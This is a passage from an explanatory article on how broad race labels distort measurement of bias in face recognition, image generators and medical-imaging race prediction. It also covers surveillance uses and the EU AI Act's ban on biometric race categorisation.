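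If the system's error rate for White people is 2%, the first laboratory will conclude that it treats the two groups about equally, and the second will conclude that it is biased. A better system can also look worse if only the second laboratory tests it. Suppose a rival product has lower error rates for all three groups (0.8%, 2.5% and 5%). The second laboratory will report an overall rate of 2.7%, and a buyer who compares this with the first laboratory's 1.9% will choose the less accurate product.

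### NIST's results by country of birth

The US standards agency NIST avoids part of this problem by testing face recognition on people from named countries. In its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), most of the photographs came with a country of birth, and only the police mugshots had race labels. NIST chose 24 countries across seven regions that had little long-distance immigration, so country of birth might be a reasonable stand-in for race.

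With good-quality photographs, false positives in 2019 were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Rates differed about a hundredfold between some countries. Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed the pattern for East Asians, so the high rates depended on how developers had built the systems as well as on the faces. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rate. A benchmark with the usual four groups could not have found this, because it has no category for American Indians.

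Algorithms have improved greatly since then, but Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences remained in September 2026. In June 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother presented detailed figures for one recent algorithm in *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), including the false match rate for pairs of men aged 20 to 35, by each man's country of birth. The table converts some of his figures for two men born in the same country.

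| Both men born in | Usual label | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | White | 1 in 24,000 |
| Iran | No clear place | 1 in 10,700 |
| Jamaica | Black | 1 in 9,100 |
| Pakistan | South Asian | 1 in 5,200 |
| China | East Asian | 1 in 3,900 |
| India | South Asian | 1 in 3,700 |
| Kenya | Black | 1 in 2,700 |
| Korea | East Asian | 1 in 2,700 |
| Philippines | Southeast Asian | 1 in 2,000 |
| Vietnam | Southeast Asian | 1 in 1,600 |
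| Ghana | Black | 1 in 1,550 |

The rate for Ghanaian men is about six times the rate for Jamaican men, although most annotators would label both groups Black. The Jamaican rate is less than three times the Polish one. A single figure for "Black" men would be too low for Ghanaians and too high for Jamaicans, and a test with mostly Jamaican volunteers would make the system look much fairer than one with mostly Ghanaians. These figures come from one algorithm at one threshold, and other algorithms may rank the countries differently.

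Age and sex can matter more than country. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, reports that the same algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, compared with between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 pairs of Nigerian men aged 20 to 35.

### Searches of a large gallery

NIST also tests one-to-many searches, using a gallery of about 350,000 people. It groups them by birthplace into Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia, and avoids a single group for Asia because it would combine people who look too different. NIST acknowledges that these regions are also coarse. Nigeria alone contains Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples, but NIST has no records of ethnic group.

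Even the meaning of "South Asia" varies. In the one-to-many tests it includes Afghanistan and Myanmar, while in Grother's chart India and Pakistan have the same region number as Iran and Iraq. The false match rate for Iranian men in that chart is about a third of the Indian rate, so including more Iranian men would lower the region's average.

The number of people from each group in the gallery also affects the false positive rate. For one algorithm, searches for East Asian women who weren't in the gallery produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. But the gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so each East Asian woman had more than three times as many chances to match someone similar. Adjusting for this reduces the ratio to about 60, if the algorithm compares each pair of photographs separately. For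 another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

NIST concludes that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more false matches for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the very young and the old. It notes exceptions and says some developers have reduced the differences since 2019. A buyer therefore needs results for the particular algorithm, since a general statement about face recognition and "Asian" faces may not apply to it.

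### Why mixing groups can lower the false match rate

A broad group's false match rate can be lower than the rate for any of the ethnic groups in it, because the broad rate also includes pairs of people from countries far apart, who hardly ever match.

In Grother's figures, an Indian man and a Chinese man match by mistake less than once in 600,000 comparisons. Suppose a tester puts equal numbers of Indian and Chinese men in one "Asian" group and pairs them at random:

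1. A quarter of the pairs are two Indian men, who match 1 time in 3,700.
2. A quarter are two Chinese men, who match 1 time in 3,900.
3. Half are one of each, who almost never match.
4. The overall rate is about 1 in 7,600, or half the rate within either country.

The figure of 1 in 7,600 would be accurate for random pairs from this group, but misleading for most real uses. If police in a mainly Indian district search a gallery of local people, nearly all the comparisons will be between Indians. A man from India would get, on average, about 0.27 false matches in a gallery of 1,000 other Indian men and about 0.001 in a gallery of 1,000 Chinese men.

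NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes comparing only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth as a partial solution for one-to-one tests. This removes the pairs of one Indian and one Chinese man, but two people born in the same region can still look quite different.

### The British police test

British police can compare a picture of an unknown person with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They make about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator and then an investigating officer must check any match, and police treat the results as intelligence, not evidence.

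The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested the database's software, made by Cognitec. The 401 volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The researchers searched for their faces in a gallery of about 180,000 custody images, split equally between Asian, Black and White people. To measure false positives, they searched for volunteers whose own pictures were not in the gallery, so any match above the threshold was a mistake.

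At a threshold of 0.8, false positives occurred in 0.04% of searches for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. At 0.9 there were no false positives for any group, but the system missed more people who were in the gallery. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. Asian volunteers therefore had a far higher rate of false positives than White volunteers at 0.8, but the lowest rate of missed matches of any group at 0.9.

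The figures for each ethnic group also hide a large difference between women and men. The last column of the table shows the group rates recalculated using the ratio of women to men among people arrested in England and Wales between 2020 and 2022.

| Group | Women | Men | Rate in the test | Rate with the sex ratio of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% | 1.4% |
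| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

Women made up more than half of the Black volunteers but about a tenth of the Black people arrested. Recalculating with the sex ratio of arrests lowers the Black rate to about a quarter of its published value and makes the Asian rate the highest. People who appear in police searches may not have the same sex ratio as people arrested, and the rate for Asian men is uncertain because there were only 45. Even so, the published order of the Black and Asian groups depends on how many women took part. The report found no statistically significant difference between these two groups.

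The comparison with White people is much more secure, though the exact ratio is uncertain. The campaign group Liberty has said that at certain settings the software is 100 times more likely to produce a false positive for an Asian face than for a White one (4.0% versus 0.04%). The standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as would be expected if only one of the 168 White volunteers had any false positives. In that case, a second such volunteer would have cut the ratio to about 50.

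The mix of people police search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm does. At a lower threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the people the software wrongly ranked first, and White men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%. Reweighting changes who is most likely to come under suspicion by mistake, but it doesn't make the algorithm fairer to a Black woman whose face police search for.

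### Whom "Asian" covers in Britain and the United States

The test used self-defined ethnicity, recorded with codes from London's Metropolitan Police. The report's definition of "Asian" covers Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and any other Asian background, but its tables add an unexplained code, A4. Newer police lists use A4 for Chinese, which older lists put under "Chinese or other". Chinese volunteers may therefore have been counted as Asian or as part of the "Mixed and Other" group, which has no error rate of its own.

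The report doesn't break down the 98 Asian volunteers or the 60,000 Asian custody images by code. Both breakdowns matter, because a Bangladeshi volunteer is more likely to match someone by mistake if the gallery contains many Bangladeshis.

In everyday British English, "Asian" usually means South Asian. The census for England and Wales counted Chinese people outside the Asian group until 2011, and in 2021 people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi origin made up about three quarters of the group. In the United States, "Asian" often means East Asian. The official American category includes both South and East Asians, but people of South Asian origin make up only about a quarter of it.

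An American who reads that British software fails on 4.0% of Asian people could easily think of Chinese or Korean faces, about which the test provides almost no evidence. How much this could mislead them depends on the algorithm. With the algorithm in Grother's chart, a group of equal numbers of Indian and Pakistani men, each compared with men from his own country, would have a false match rate of about 1 in 4,300. A group of Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese men, who are also "Asian", would have about twice that rate, or 1 in 2,200.

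### What became of the replacement algorithm

When the Home Office published these results, it had already bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and every wrong one scored 3,051 or less, so any threshold between these values gave no errors for any group.

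To see whether differences would appear, the researchers also lowered the threshold until 5% of searches produced a false positive. The rates were then 6.3% for Asian volunteers, 6.6% for Black volunteers and 3.5% for White volunteers. These differences were not statistically significant, though a test with so few people can miss a moderate difference. The gap is still far smaller than the one found with the old software.

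The result with no errors is good evidence of an improvement, but the broad labels make its limits harder to see. If none of 98 volunteers has a false match, the true share of people who would be falsely matched could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If only ten of the 98 were Bangladeshi, the share among Bangladeshis could be as high as 26%. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test gallery, and many algorithms produce more false positives as the gallery grows.

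Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, gave a similar caution about an earlier test of different police software, calling it "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Even a new version of the same product may behave differently. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was current, and that the company said its updates had greatly reduced bias.

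The new algorithm did not immediately replace the old one. The Home Office planned to test it in police work in early 2026. In *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a March letter to the Home Secretary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights inferred from a minister's reply that police outside the pilot were still using the old software. The committee asked for a timetable, and asked whether police would have to use the settings at which the test had found no bias. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) had said only that the recommended settings would draw on the test and other evidence, and that police could consider changing them later.

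Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes an earlier dispute over settings, in which police chiefs ordered a higher threshold after learning of the old software's bias in September 2024, and police forces argued against the change. An algorithm that is fair at one threshold can be unfair at another, so testing protects people only if police use the threshold that was tested.

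### Balanced datasets of typical faces

A dataset can have equal numbers of people under each race label and still contain little variety. Suppose two datasets each have 4,000 faces, with 1,000 under each of four labels, and each label covers four ethnic groups. The first dataset has 250 faces from every ethnic group. In the second, each label has 970 faces from one ethnic group and 10 from each of the other three.

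One common measure of diversity is the chance that two faces picked at random belong to different groups.

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of different race labels | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of different ethnic groups | 94% | 76% |

Both datasets get the highest possible diversity score for four race labels. Only the count by ethnic group shows that the second has hardly any variety within each label.

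The usual ways of collecting pictures tend to produce datasets like the second. An image search for "Indian woman" tends to return pictures that closely fit the words, and removing faces whose label is in doubt narrows the range further. If a label still has too few faces, the dataset's makers often run more searches of the same kind, which add more faces of the typical kind. Few datasets record ethnic groups, so nobody can directly measure how much the range has narrowed.

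A test on typical faces can make a system look better than it is. If a face detector misses 1% of people from the most common ethnic group under a label and 6% of the others, it will miss about 4.8% of that label's faces in the first dataset and 1.2% in the second. When the test measures false matches, using faces from one ethnic group can instead make the system look worse, because people from the same group resemble each other more. By Grother's figures, an "Asian" group made up only of Indian men would have twice the false match rate of one split between Indian and Chinese men.

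Training on the second dataset has a similar weakness. A developer could truthfully say that each race had equal weight, even though the model had learned from only ten faces in most of the ethnic groups. Copying those ten pictures until they balanced the other 970 would add no new people.

### Generated images with one look per group

Image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, often make people in the same group look similar. They learn from captioned pictures which looks usually go with which words. Many also use a technique called guidance, which makes each picture fit the description more closely but reduces the variety between pictures. A user who asks for 100 Indian people may therefore repeatedly get the look most strongly associated with the word "Indian", with less variety than there is among real Indians.

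For *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes* (Rest of World, 2023), reporters asked the image generator Midjourney for "an Indian person", and almost all of the pictures showed an old man with a beard. A count by race would not have revealed the problem, since most people would call the person in every picture Indian.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) examined how similar Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, made people of the same race look. It showed nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. The researchers also adapted the generator to produce more varied faces within each group. Newer generators may do better or worse.

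AlDahoul and colleagues trained their own classifier and used it to count how often each race appeared. A classifier can recognise typical faces more easily than unusual ones, so their counts could have the same problem they were studying. Their finding about beards and clothing is less vulnerable to this problem because anyone can check it by looking at the pictures.

Other recent studies have the same problem. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* compared only the shares of four broad groups with the census, so a generator could score well even if it drew the same Korean-looking face for every Asian person. Wei and colleagues merged the Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern groups, so their counts can't show whether a generator draws all three or only one.

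When a classifier does the counting, a less varied image generator can get a higher count. Suppose two generators each draw 100 Black people. The first draws only people who look West African, while the second draws 60 who look West African and 40 who look Ethiopian. If the classifier labels 98% of the West African faces Black but only 60% of the Ethiopian ones, it will count 98 Black people from the first generator and about 83 from the second. A developer trying to raise the second generator's count would have a reason to replace its Ethiopian faces with West African ones.

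Researchers can avoid race classifiers by generating many faces from the same description and measuring how similar they are. Face recognition networks provide a similarity score, but NIST's results show that they give higher scores to some groups. A high score for generated Vietnamese faces could therefore be due to the network rather than the generator. Using the same network to score an equal number of real photographs of Vietnamese people would help separate the two effects.

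### What a disparity between broad groups can show

Still, broad labels have exposed serious problems. The British test used only three ethnic groups and found that the police software made far more mistakes for two of them. In the *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues, speaking for elected police and crime commissioners, called this a "concerning in-built bias". If the researchers had waited for everyone to agree on the boundaries of "Asian" before using the label, the bias might have stayed hidden longer.

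This defence is correct about large differences because an average can't be higher than all the rates that go into it, although it can hide a high one. If the rate for a mixed group of Asian volunteers is 4.0%, at least one of the ethnic groups among them must have a rate of 4.0% or more. Chance could still produce a high average in a small sample, but in this case the difference from White people was too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

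The same reasoning doesn't work for low rates. Suppose a system makes no mistakes for 980 of the 1,000 people under a label but fails on 5% of the other 20, who all belong to one ethnic group. The average error rate is 0.1%, so the system seems to work well for everyone. A test with broad labels can therefore give good reason to think a system is unfair, but it can't show that the system is fair to every ethnic group under a label. The result for the new Idemia algorithm has this weakness, since the researchers used the same labels to look for bias and to report that they had found none.

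A large difference in error rates between broad groups is enough reason to raise a threshold, delay a purchase, check past matches or test more people from the affected groups. It doesn't support the claim that the software wrongly matches 4% of Pakistanis, or that Black people are worse affected than Asian people, when that ranking depends on how many women took part. It also doesn't show what causes the errors, since ethnic groups can differ in face shape, in how often they appear in training data and in how many similar people the gallery contains.

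Regulators can also act on a disparity without labelling anyone's face. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Federal regulators banned the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years, partly because false matches were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. A comparison between neighbourhoods can't show whether Black customers had more false matches than White customers in the same store, but it was enough to show that the mistakes fell more heavily on some communities than on others.

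## Predicting a person's race from an image

Some classifiers match race labels so reliably that race may seem to be a real property, visible in the image to any model good enough to detect it. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The classifier's answers match the race labels of nearly everyone in the test.
2. Those labels give people's true races.
3. A classifier could match the labels only by detecting race itself.
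4. The result holds for people in general, not only for those in the test.

Studies of race prediction usually establish only step 1.

### Why accuracy doesn't show that race is visible

A classifier's accuracy is how often it agrees with the recorded labels, so one that repeats the annotators' mistakes will score well. Self-reported labels avoid this problem, but they record which category a person chose, and the categories on official forms change, so the same face can get a different label.

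A classifier can also predict a label from features that are only correlated with it. For example, a model could learn to tell street photographs taken in Northern Ireland from ones taken in the Republic of Ireland by using speed-limit signs, number plates and the colour of the line at the edge of the road. It might be right nearly every time, but it would be detecting the effects of a real political border rather than anything in the landscape that makes a field Irish or British.

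Models can also predict race from data other than images. *Bias in vital signs* (2025) used only patients' vital signs, such as heart rate, to predict whether they had identified as Black or White. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.74, which is the chance that it gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen White one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can therefore predict race better than chance from measurements that few people would consider racial traits.

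A high score may also depend on whose faces were in the test. FairFace's classifier did far worse on Latino faces than on White ones. Dataset makers also often remove faces whose race is in doubt before measuring accuracy, so the score is little evidence of how well a classifier would do on those faces.

These objections don't show that races are unreal. People who think race is ancestry and people who think it is social position can both expect a photograph to contain clues to it, so we can't tell from high accuracy which view is right.

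### Race prediction from medical scans

This reply is harder to defend for medical images. They don't show hairstyles or skin colour, and radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. The patients also reported their own race, so the labels can't come from annotators' stereotypes about faces.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks on several kinds of scan from nine datasets. The three chest X-ray datasets each had more than 220,000 images, while the hand X-rays came from only 691 patients. The researchers tested some models on new patients from the dataset used for training and others on patients from a different dataset. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients.

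| Type of scan | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | – |
| Mammogram | 0.81 | – |

A model with an AUC of 0.98 can mislabel more than 2% of patients. In CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection, about 7% of the patients recorded as Asian, Black or White are Black. If the model's scores for Black patients and for the others follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 allows a threshold at which it mislabels about 7% of each group. Because there are 14 times as many other patients, slightly more than half of those it labelled Black would not be Black. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes but miss more Black patients.

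Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether simpler clues could explain how the models predicted race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the image models still scored between 0.91 and 0.95. However, a model trained on patients with equal rates of disease in each group scored only 0.75. It may have scored lower because it lost clues about disease or because it had fewer images to learn from.

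The researchers also altered the images to find out where the information about race was. In most cases, one ninth of a chest X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole picture. Removing the brightest areas, which include bone, made little difference. Models still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Blurring the images had a larger effect, reducing the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72.

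In the paper's summary, Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the models were not relying on proxies for race, but these tests don't rule that out. Two people with the same BMI can carry fat in different places, which an X-ray shows. In the discussion, they say only that they could not identify any feature that explained the result. They define race as a social, political and legal construct, and don't treat the result as evidence that it is biological.

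The result also covers only some patients. Gichoya and colleagues excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them in different ways, and they excluded groups with too few people, such as Native Americans. Race was unknown for a further 15% of patients in one large dataset and 28% in another. The models therefore separated three groups that American hospitals record fairly consistently, and nobody tested them on the people who are hardest to classify.

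### Clues from how the scan was made

In a chest X-ray, the beam usually passes from back to front if the patient can stand, but often from front to back if the patient is in bed, which makes the heart look larger. If one racial group is X-rayed in bed more often than others, the beam's direction, or "view position", becomes a clue to race.

*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter as evidence that technical factors such as view position contribute a great deal to race prediction. According to the title of Lotter's study, accounting for these factors also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of a model to miss disease more often in some groups.

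A single factor of this kind can't explain an AUC of 0.97. For a clue that is either present or absent, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' rates. If 60% of Black patients and 40% of White patients were X-rayed in bed, view position alone would give an AUC of 0.6. Reaching 0.97 would take a difference of 94 percentage points. Many small differences together could produce a higher AUC than one alone, but only if they were fairly independent of one another.

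Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested some of these factors in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. They first reduced 298,827 X-rays to the share of pixels at each level of grey, which removed the structure of the images. The best model still distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77. Overall brightness and contrast therefore carry some of the information, though both depend on the patient's body as well as the X-ray machine.

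They then used whole images from one scanner model and held the voltage and exposure settings fixed. The AUC stayed at 0.99. This is strong evidence that those settings are not the main source of the signal, but they did not control for view position.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays and selected the images it labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. They then used AI to compare the two sets and describe the differences in words. The White set had more medical devices, such as ports for delivering drugs, and more signs of disease, while the Asian set had more images that looked normal. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors.

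Their evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The classifier was right only about 75% of the time, so it may not have learned whatever the stronger models use. The comparison also finds differences between two sets of images without showing that the classifier relied on them. The system's descriptions use the vocabulary of radiology reports, which mention tubes and tumours far more often than the thickness of fat under the skin.

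### Clues from the body and from the mix of patients

*An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) used heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, all taken on one magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner. The researchers matched 218 Black participants with 218 White participants by age and sex, then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart.

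| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 96% |
| Image with the heart blurred | 91% |
| Outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle only | 74% |
| Image cropped tightly around the heart | 55% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the information was outside the heart. Maps of what influenced the classifier most often highlighted other parts of the body, such as fat under the skin, and image artefacts. Some of these artefacts are faint echoes of the skin and fat layers, so they partly reflect anatomy. The Black participants also had a higher average BMI (28.6 versus 26.9). The outlines did better than the cropped images, perhaps because they kept the heart's position in the frame.

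The test set has only 84 people, so small differences between these figures mean little, but the drop from 96% to 55% is too large to be chance. The drop also fits a result from heart ultrasound, which shows little except the heart. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained models on ultrasound videos from two Californian health systems. When they tested a model trained on one system's videos on patients from the other, it predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71.

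Duffy and colleagues then varied the proportions of men and women in each racial group. When the proportions were equal, the AUC for identifying White patients was 0.57. As they made the White group more male and the other group more female, the model appeared to get better at predicting race. When every White patient was a man and every other patient a woman, it did about as well as a model that predicted sex, because predicting sex was then enough to predict race. A real hospital's patients would never be so unbalanced, but racial groups often differ a little in age, sex and many diseases at once. In this study, a list of patients' other illnesses predicted whether they were White with an AUC of 0.62, without any images.

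### What would decide between the explanations

No single explanation accounts for all these results. The table sets out the main candidates and a test for each.

| Source of the signal | Evidence for it | Evidence that it isn't enough | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the scan was made | Lotter's work on view position | AUC of 0.99 with scanner model and exposure fixed (Burns and colleagues) | Scan the same people with different settings and see whether the predicted race changes |
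| Illness and medical care | Diagnoses predict race slightly; devices differ between groups (Shen and colleagues) | AUC above 0.9 among patients with no disease on the X-ray (Gichoya and colleagues) | Scan healthy volunteers recruited outside hospitals |
| Body build | Signal in fat and other tissue around the heart (Lee and colleagues) | BMI alone gives 0.55, though it is a crude measure | Match people on detailed body measurements |
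| Inherited traits linked to ancestry | Signal persists across hospitals and types of scan | None of these studies measured ancestry | Compare predictions with DNA in people whose ancestry and self-reported race differ |

The results with one scanner make it unlikely that technical settings explain most of the signal. Average differences in body tissue are a more likely explanation, though the other factors probably contribute. The tissue differences could come from ancestry, diet, work or income, and researchers can't separate these causes using a scan.

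Even if ancestry were the main cause, the models would have detected inherited traits that correlate with certain labels in certain countries. A model trained in the United States could be tested on X-rays from Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea. If it labelled both groups Black, its predictions would reflect a resemblance between peoples who are not closely related. If it labelled neither group Black, it would probably have learned the traits of people with West African ancestry, who are only some of the people the label is supposed to cover.

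The ability to predict race also doesn't prove that a diagnostic model uses race. Sutariya and Petersen trained models to diagnose disease, then measured how well a second model could predict race from what the first had learned. The AUC was only about 0.62 on X-rays from another hospital system. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC to 0.59 and barely affected diagnostic performance, but it made no difference to race prediction on X-rays from the original hospital. A 2024 MIT News article, reprinted by Everyday AI, reports that the models best at predicting patients' demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This correlation is a reason to check every diagnostic model, but it doesn't show that race prediction causes the gaps.

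### Uses on individuals and the two wrongs they can do

In surveillance, the best-documented example is a Chinese test of software meant to recognise Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whom China has detained in large numbers. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*, by IPVM, which studies video surveillance, describes a confidential report from January 2018 that IPVM found on Huawei's website. The report covers a trial of Megvii's face recognition software with Huawei's cameras and servers, and lists a "Uyghur alarm" among the system's basic functions.

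Huawei and Megvii tested a system that estimated the age, sex and ethnicity of people in a crowd, according to a Washington Post article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Huawei tested facial recognition software that could identify minorities*. When the system classified a face as Uyghur, it could raise an alarm, which could bring that person to the attention of the police. A Huawei spokesman called it "simply a test" that had not been used in the real world, according to Newshub's *Huawei tests facial recognition system to track ethnic minorities* (2020). Megvii said its technology was not designed to target ethnic groups, according to ID Tech's *Huawei, Megvii Designed Facial Recognition System to Target Uighur Minorities*. The document about the test shows that the companies tried this function, but not whether police used the system or how often its alarms were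 right.

An alarm like this could be wrong most of the time. Suppose one person in 1,000 on a city street is Uyghur, and the software correctly flags 95% of Uyghurs but also 1% of everyone else. Among a million passers-by, it would flag 950 Uyghurs and 9,990 other people, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

It is wrong to assign people a false racial category, and it is also wrong to sort them by race at all. Better software could reduce the first wrong but make the second worse. If the alarm never made a mistake, police would leave the 9,990 other people alone but could find every Uyghur who walked past. An objection based only on the error rate would not apply to that system.

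Advertising can involve the same two wrongs. A property company might guess race from profile pictures and show its best flats only to people it labels White. A White man mislabelled as Latino would miss those flats because of the software's error. A Black woman labelled correctly would also miss them, because the company sorts people by race, and more accurate labels would not fix that.

The objection to sorting people by race is strongest when a label affects how someone treats the person labeled. It is weaker when a researcher labels faces to find out whether a system fails more often on Black people, because the labels are used to compare error rates and no decision about anyone pictured depends on them.

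Anyone can use a chatbot that accepts pictures to predict a person's race. If a landlord uploads a photograph of an applicant and asks what race she is, the chatbot can offer only her observed race, meaning the race others would assign her from her appearance. Small vision-language models often confuse neighbouring categories. If the applicant is a Naga woman from Northeast India, a confident answer of "East Asian" would be wrong about her origins. The chatbot could avoid that mistake by describing her visible features or explaining that a picture doesn't settle the question. But if the landlord wants to reject Asian applicants, an accurate answer would help him discriminate. A safeguard therefore has to account for why the user is asking as well as whether the answer is accurate.

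### What European Union law bans

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act bans certain systems that predict race from bodily data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give 2 February 2025 as the date from which the ban applies. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a case must meet five conditions:

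1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system, meaning one that assigns people to categories based on biometric data, such as data about their faces or voices.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so based on their biometric data.
5. Its purpose is to work out at least one characteristic on a fixed list: race, religion or philosophy, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life.

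The Commission's examples of banned systems include software that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs to choose which advertisements to show them. Software that guesses race for the same purpose would meet the same conditions. A system that claims to infer race from a voice is also banned.

Article 5(1)(g) does not ban sorting people by skin or eye colour, even though skin colour often suggests a race. A shop could therefore record that a customer has dark skin without breaking it, as long as the system doesn't go on to infer race. Treating the customer worse because of their skin colour could still break anti-discrimination laws. The definition also leaves out categorisation that is a technically necessary part of another service, such as a filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own faces.

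Some cases are less clear. A system that analyses a crowd as a whole is outside the ban, but software would usually estimate a crowd's racial make-up by labelling each face first. The list of characteristics includes race but not ethnic origin, which EU data protection law names separately. A court might still decide that a Uyghur detector infers race or religion. If the court found neither, the system would probably be "high-risk", which the Act regulates but doesn't ban.

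General-purpose chatbots are also hard to classify. The Future of Privacy Forum emphasises a system's objective and design, which would make a chatbot a less obvious target than software sold to detect race. But the ban also covers use, so an employer who used a chatbot to sort job applicants' photographs by race could break it. The Commission's guidelines list personal, non-professional activity among the exclusions from the Act, which may protect someone who asks a chatbot about a person's race out of curiosity.

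### The exception for datasets and the 2026 change

Article 5(1)(g) makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. The Commission's guidelines explain that developers may need such labels to make training data representative and prevent discrimination. A team could therefore use a race classifier to label a lawfully acquired collection of faces and compare error rates, but a shop couldn't run the same classifier on its customers to decide how to treat them.

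The exception's wording on police is harder to interpret. The text reproduced by Prighter also exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read alone, those words could let police sort people by race with few limits under this article. In its summary, the Commission interprets the exception more narrowly, as allowing the labelling of datasets in settings that include police work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

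A race label exempt from this ban may still be unlawful under other rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has no exception for consent. If a customer agreed to let a cosmetics company infer her race from a photograph, the GDPR might allow it while the AI Act banned it. The Future of Privacy Forum says regulators need to clarify how the two laws interact.

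The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, changed the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias. It was adopted on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, Article 10(5) had given only providers of high-risk AI systems specific permission to use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment deleted this paragraph and added Article 4a, according to the legislative tracker BILL. The law firm Freshfields explains that the permission now extends to the providers of all AI systems and to the organisations that use them, called deployers.

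Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a provider of a high-risk system may still process sensitive data only when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must also limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once the bias is corrected. DLA Piper, another law firm, describes these safeguards as cumulative, so a provider must meet all of them.

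Suppose a company wants to test whether its face recognition system makes more false matches for Black users. Article 4a could allow the company to collect race labels for the test if less sensitive data would not reveal the problem. The article would not allow the company to keep the labels and use them to choose which advertisements those users see.

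## What can be recorded instead, and when race is still needed

Race labels are a rough guide to ancestry and appearance, so a dataset maker interested in either can usually record something better. But police, landlords and employers sometimes treat people differently because of their perceived race. A dataset without race labels may not show this, and researchers disagree about whether anything could replace them.

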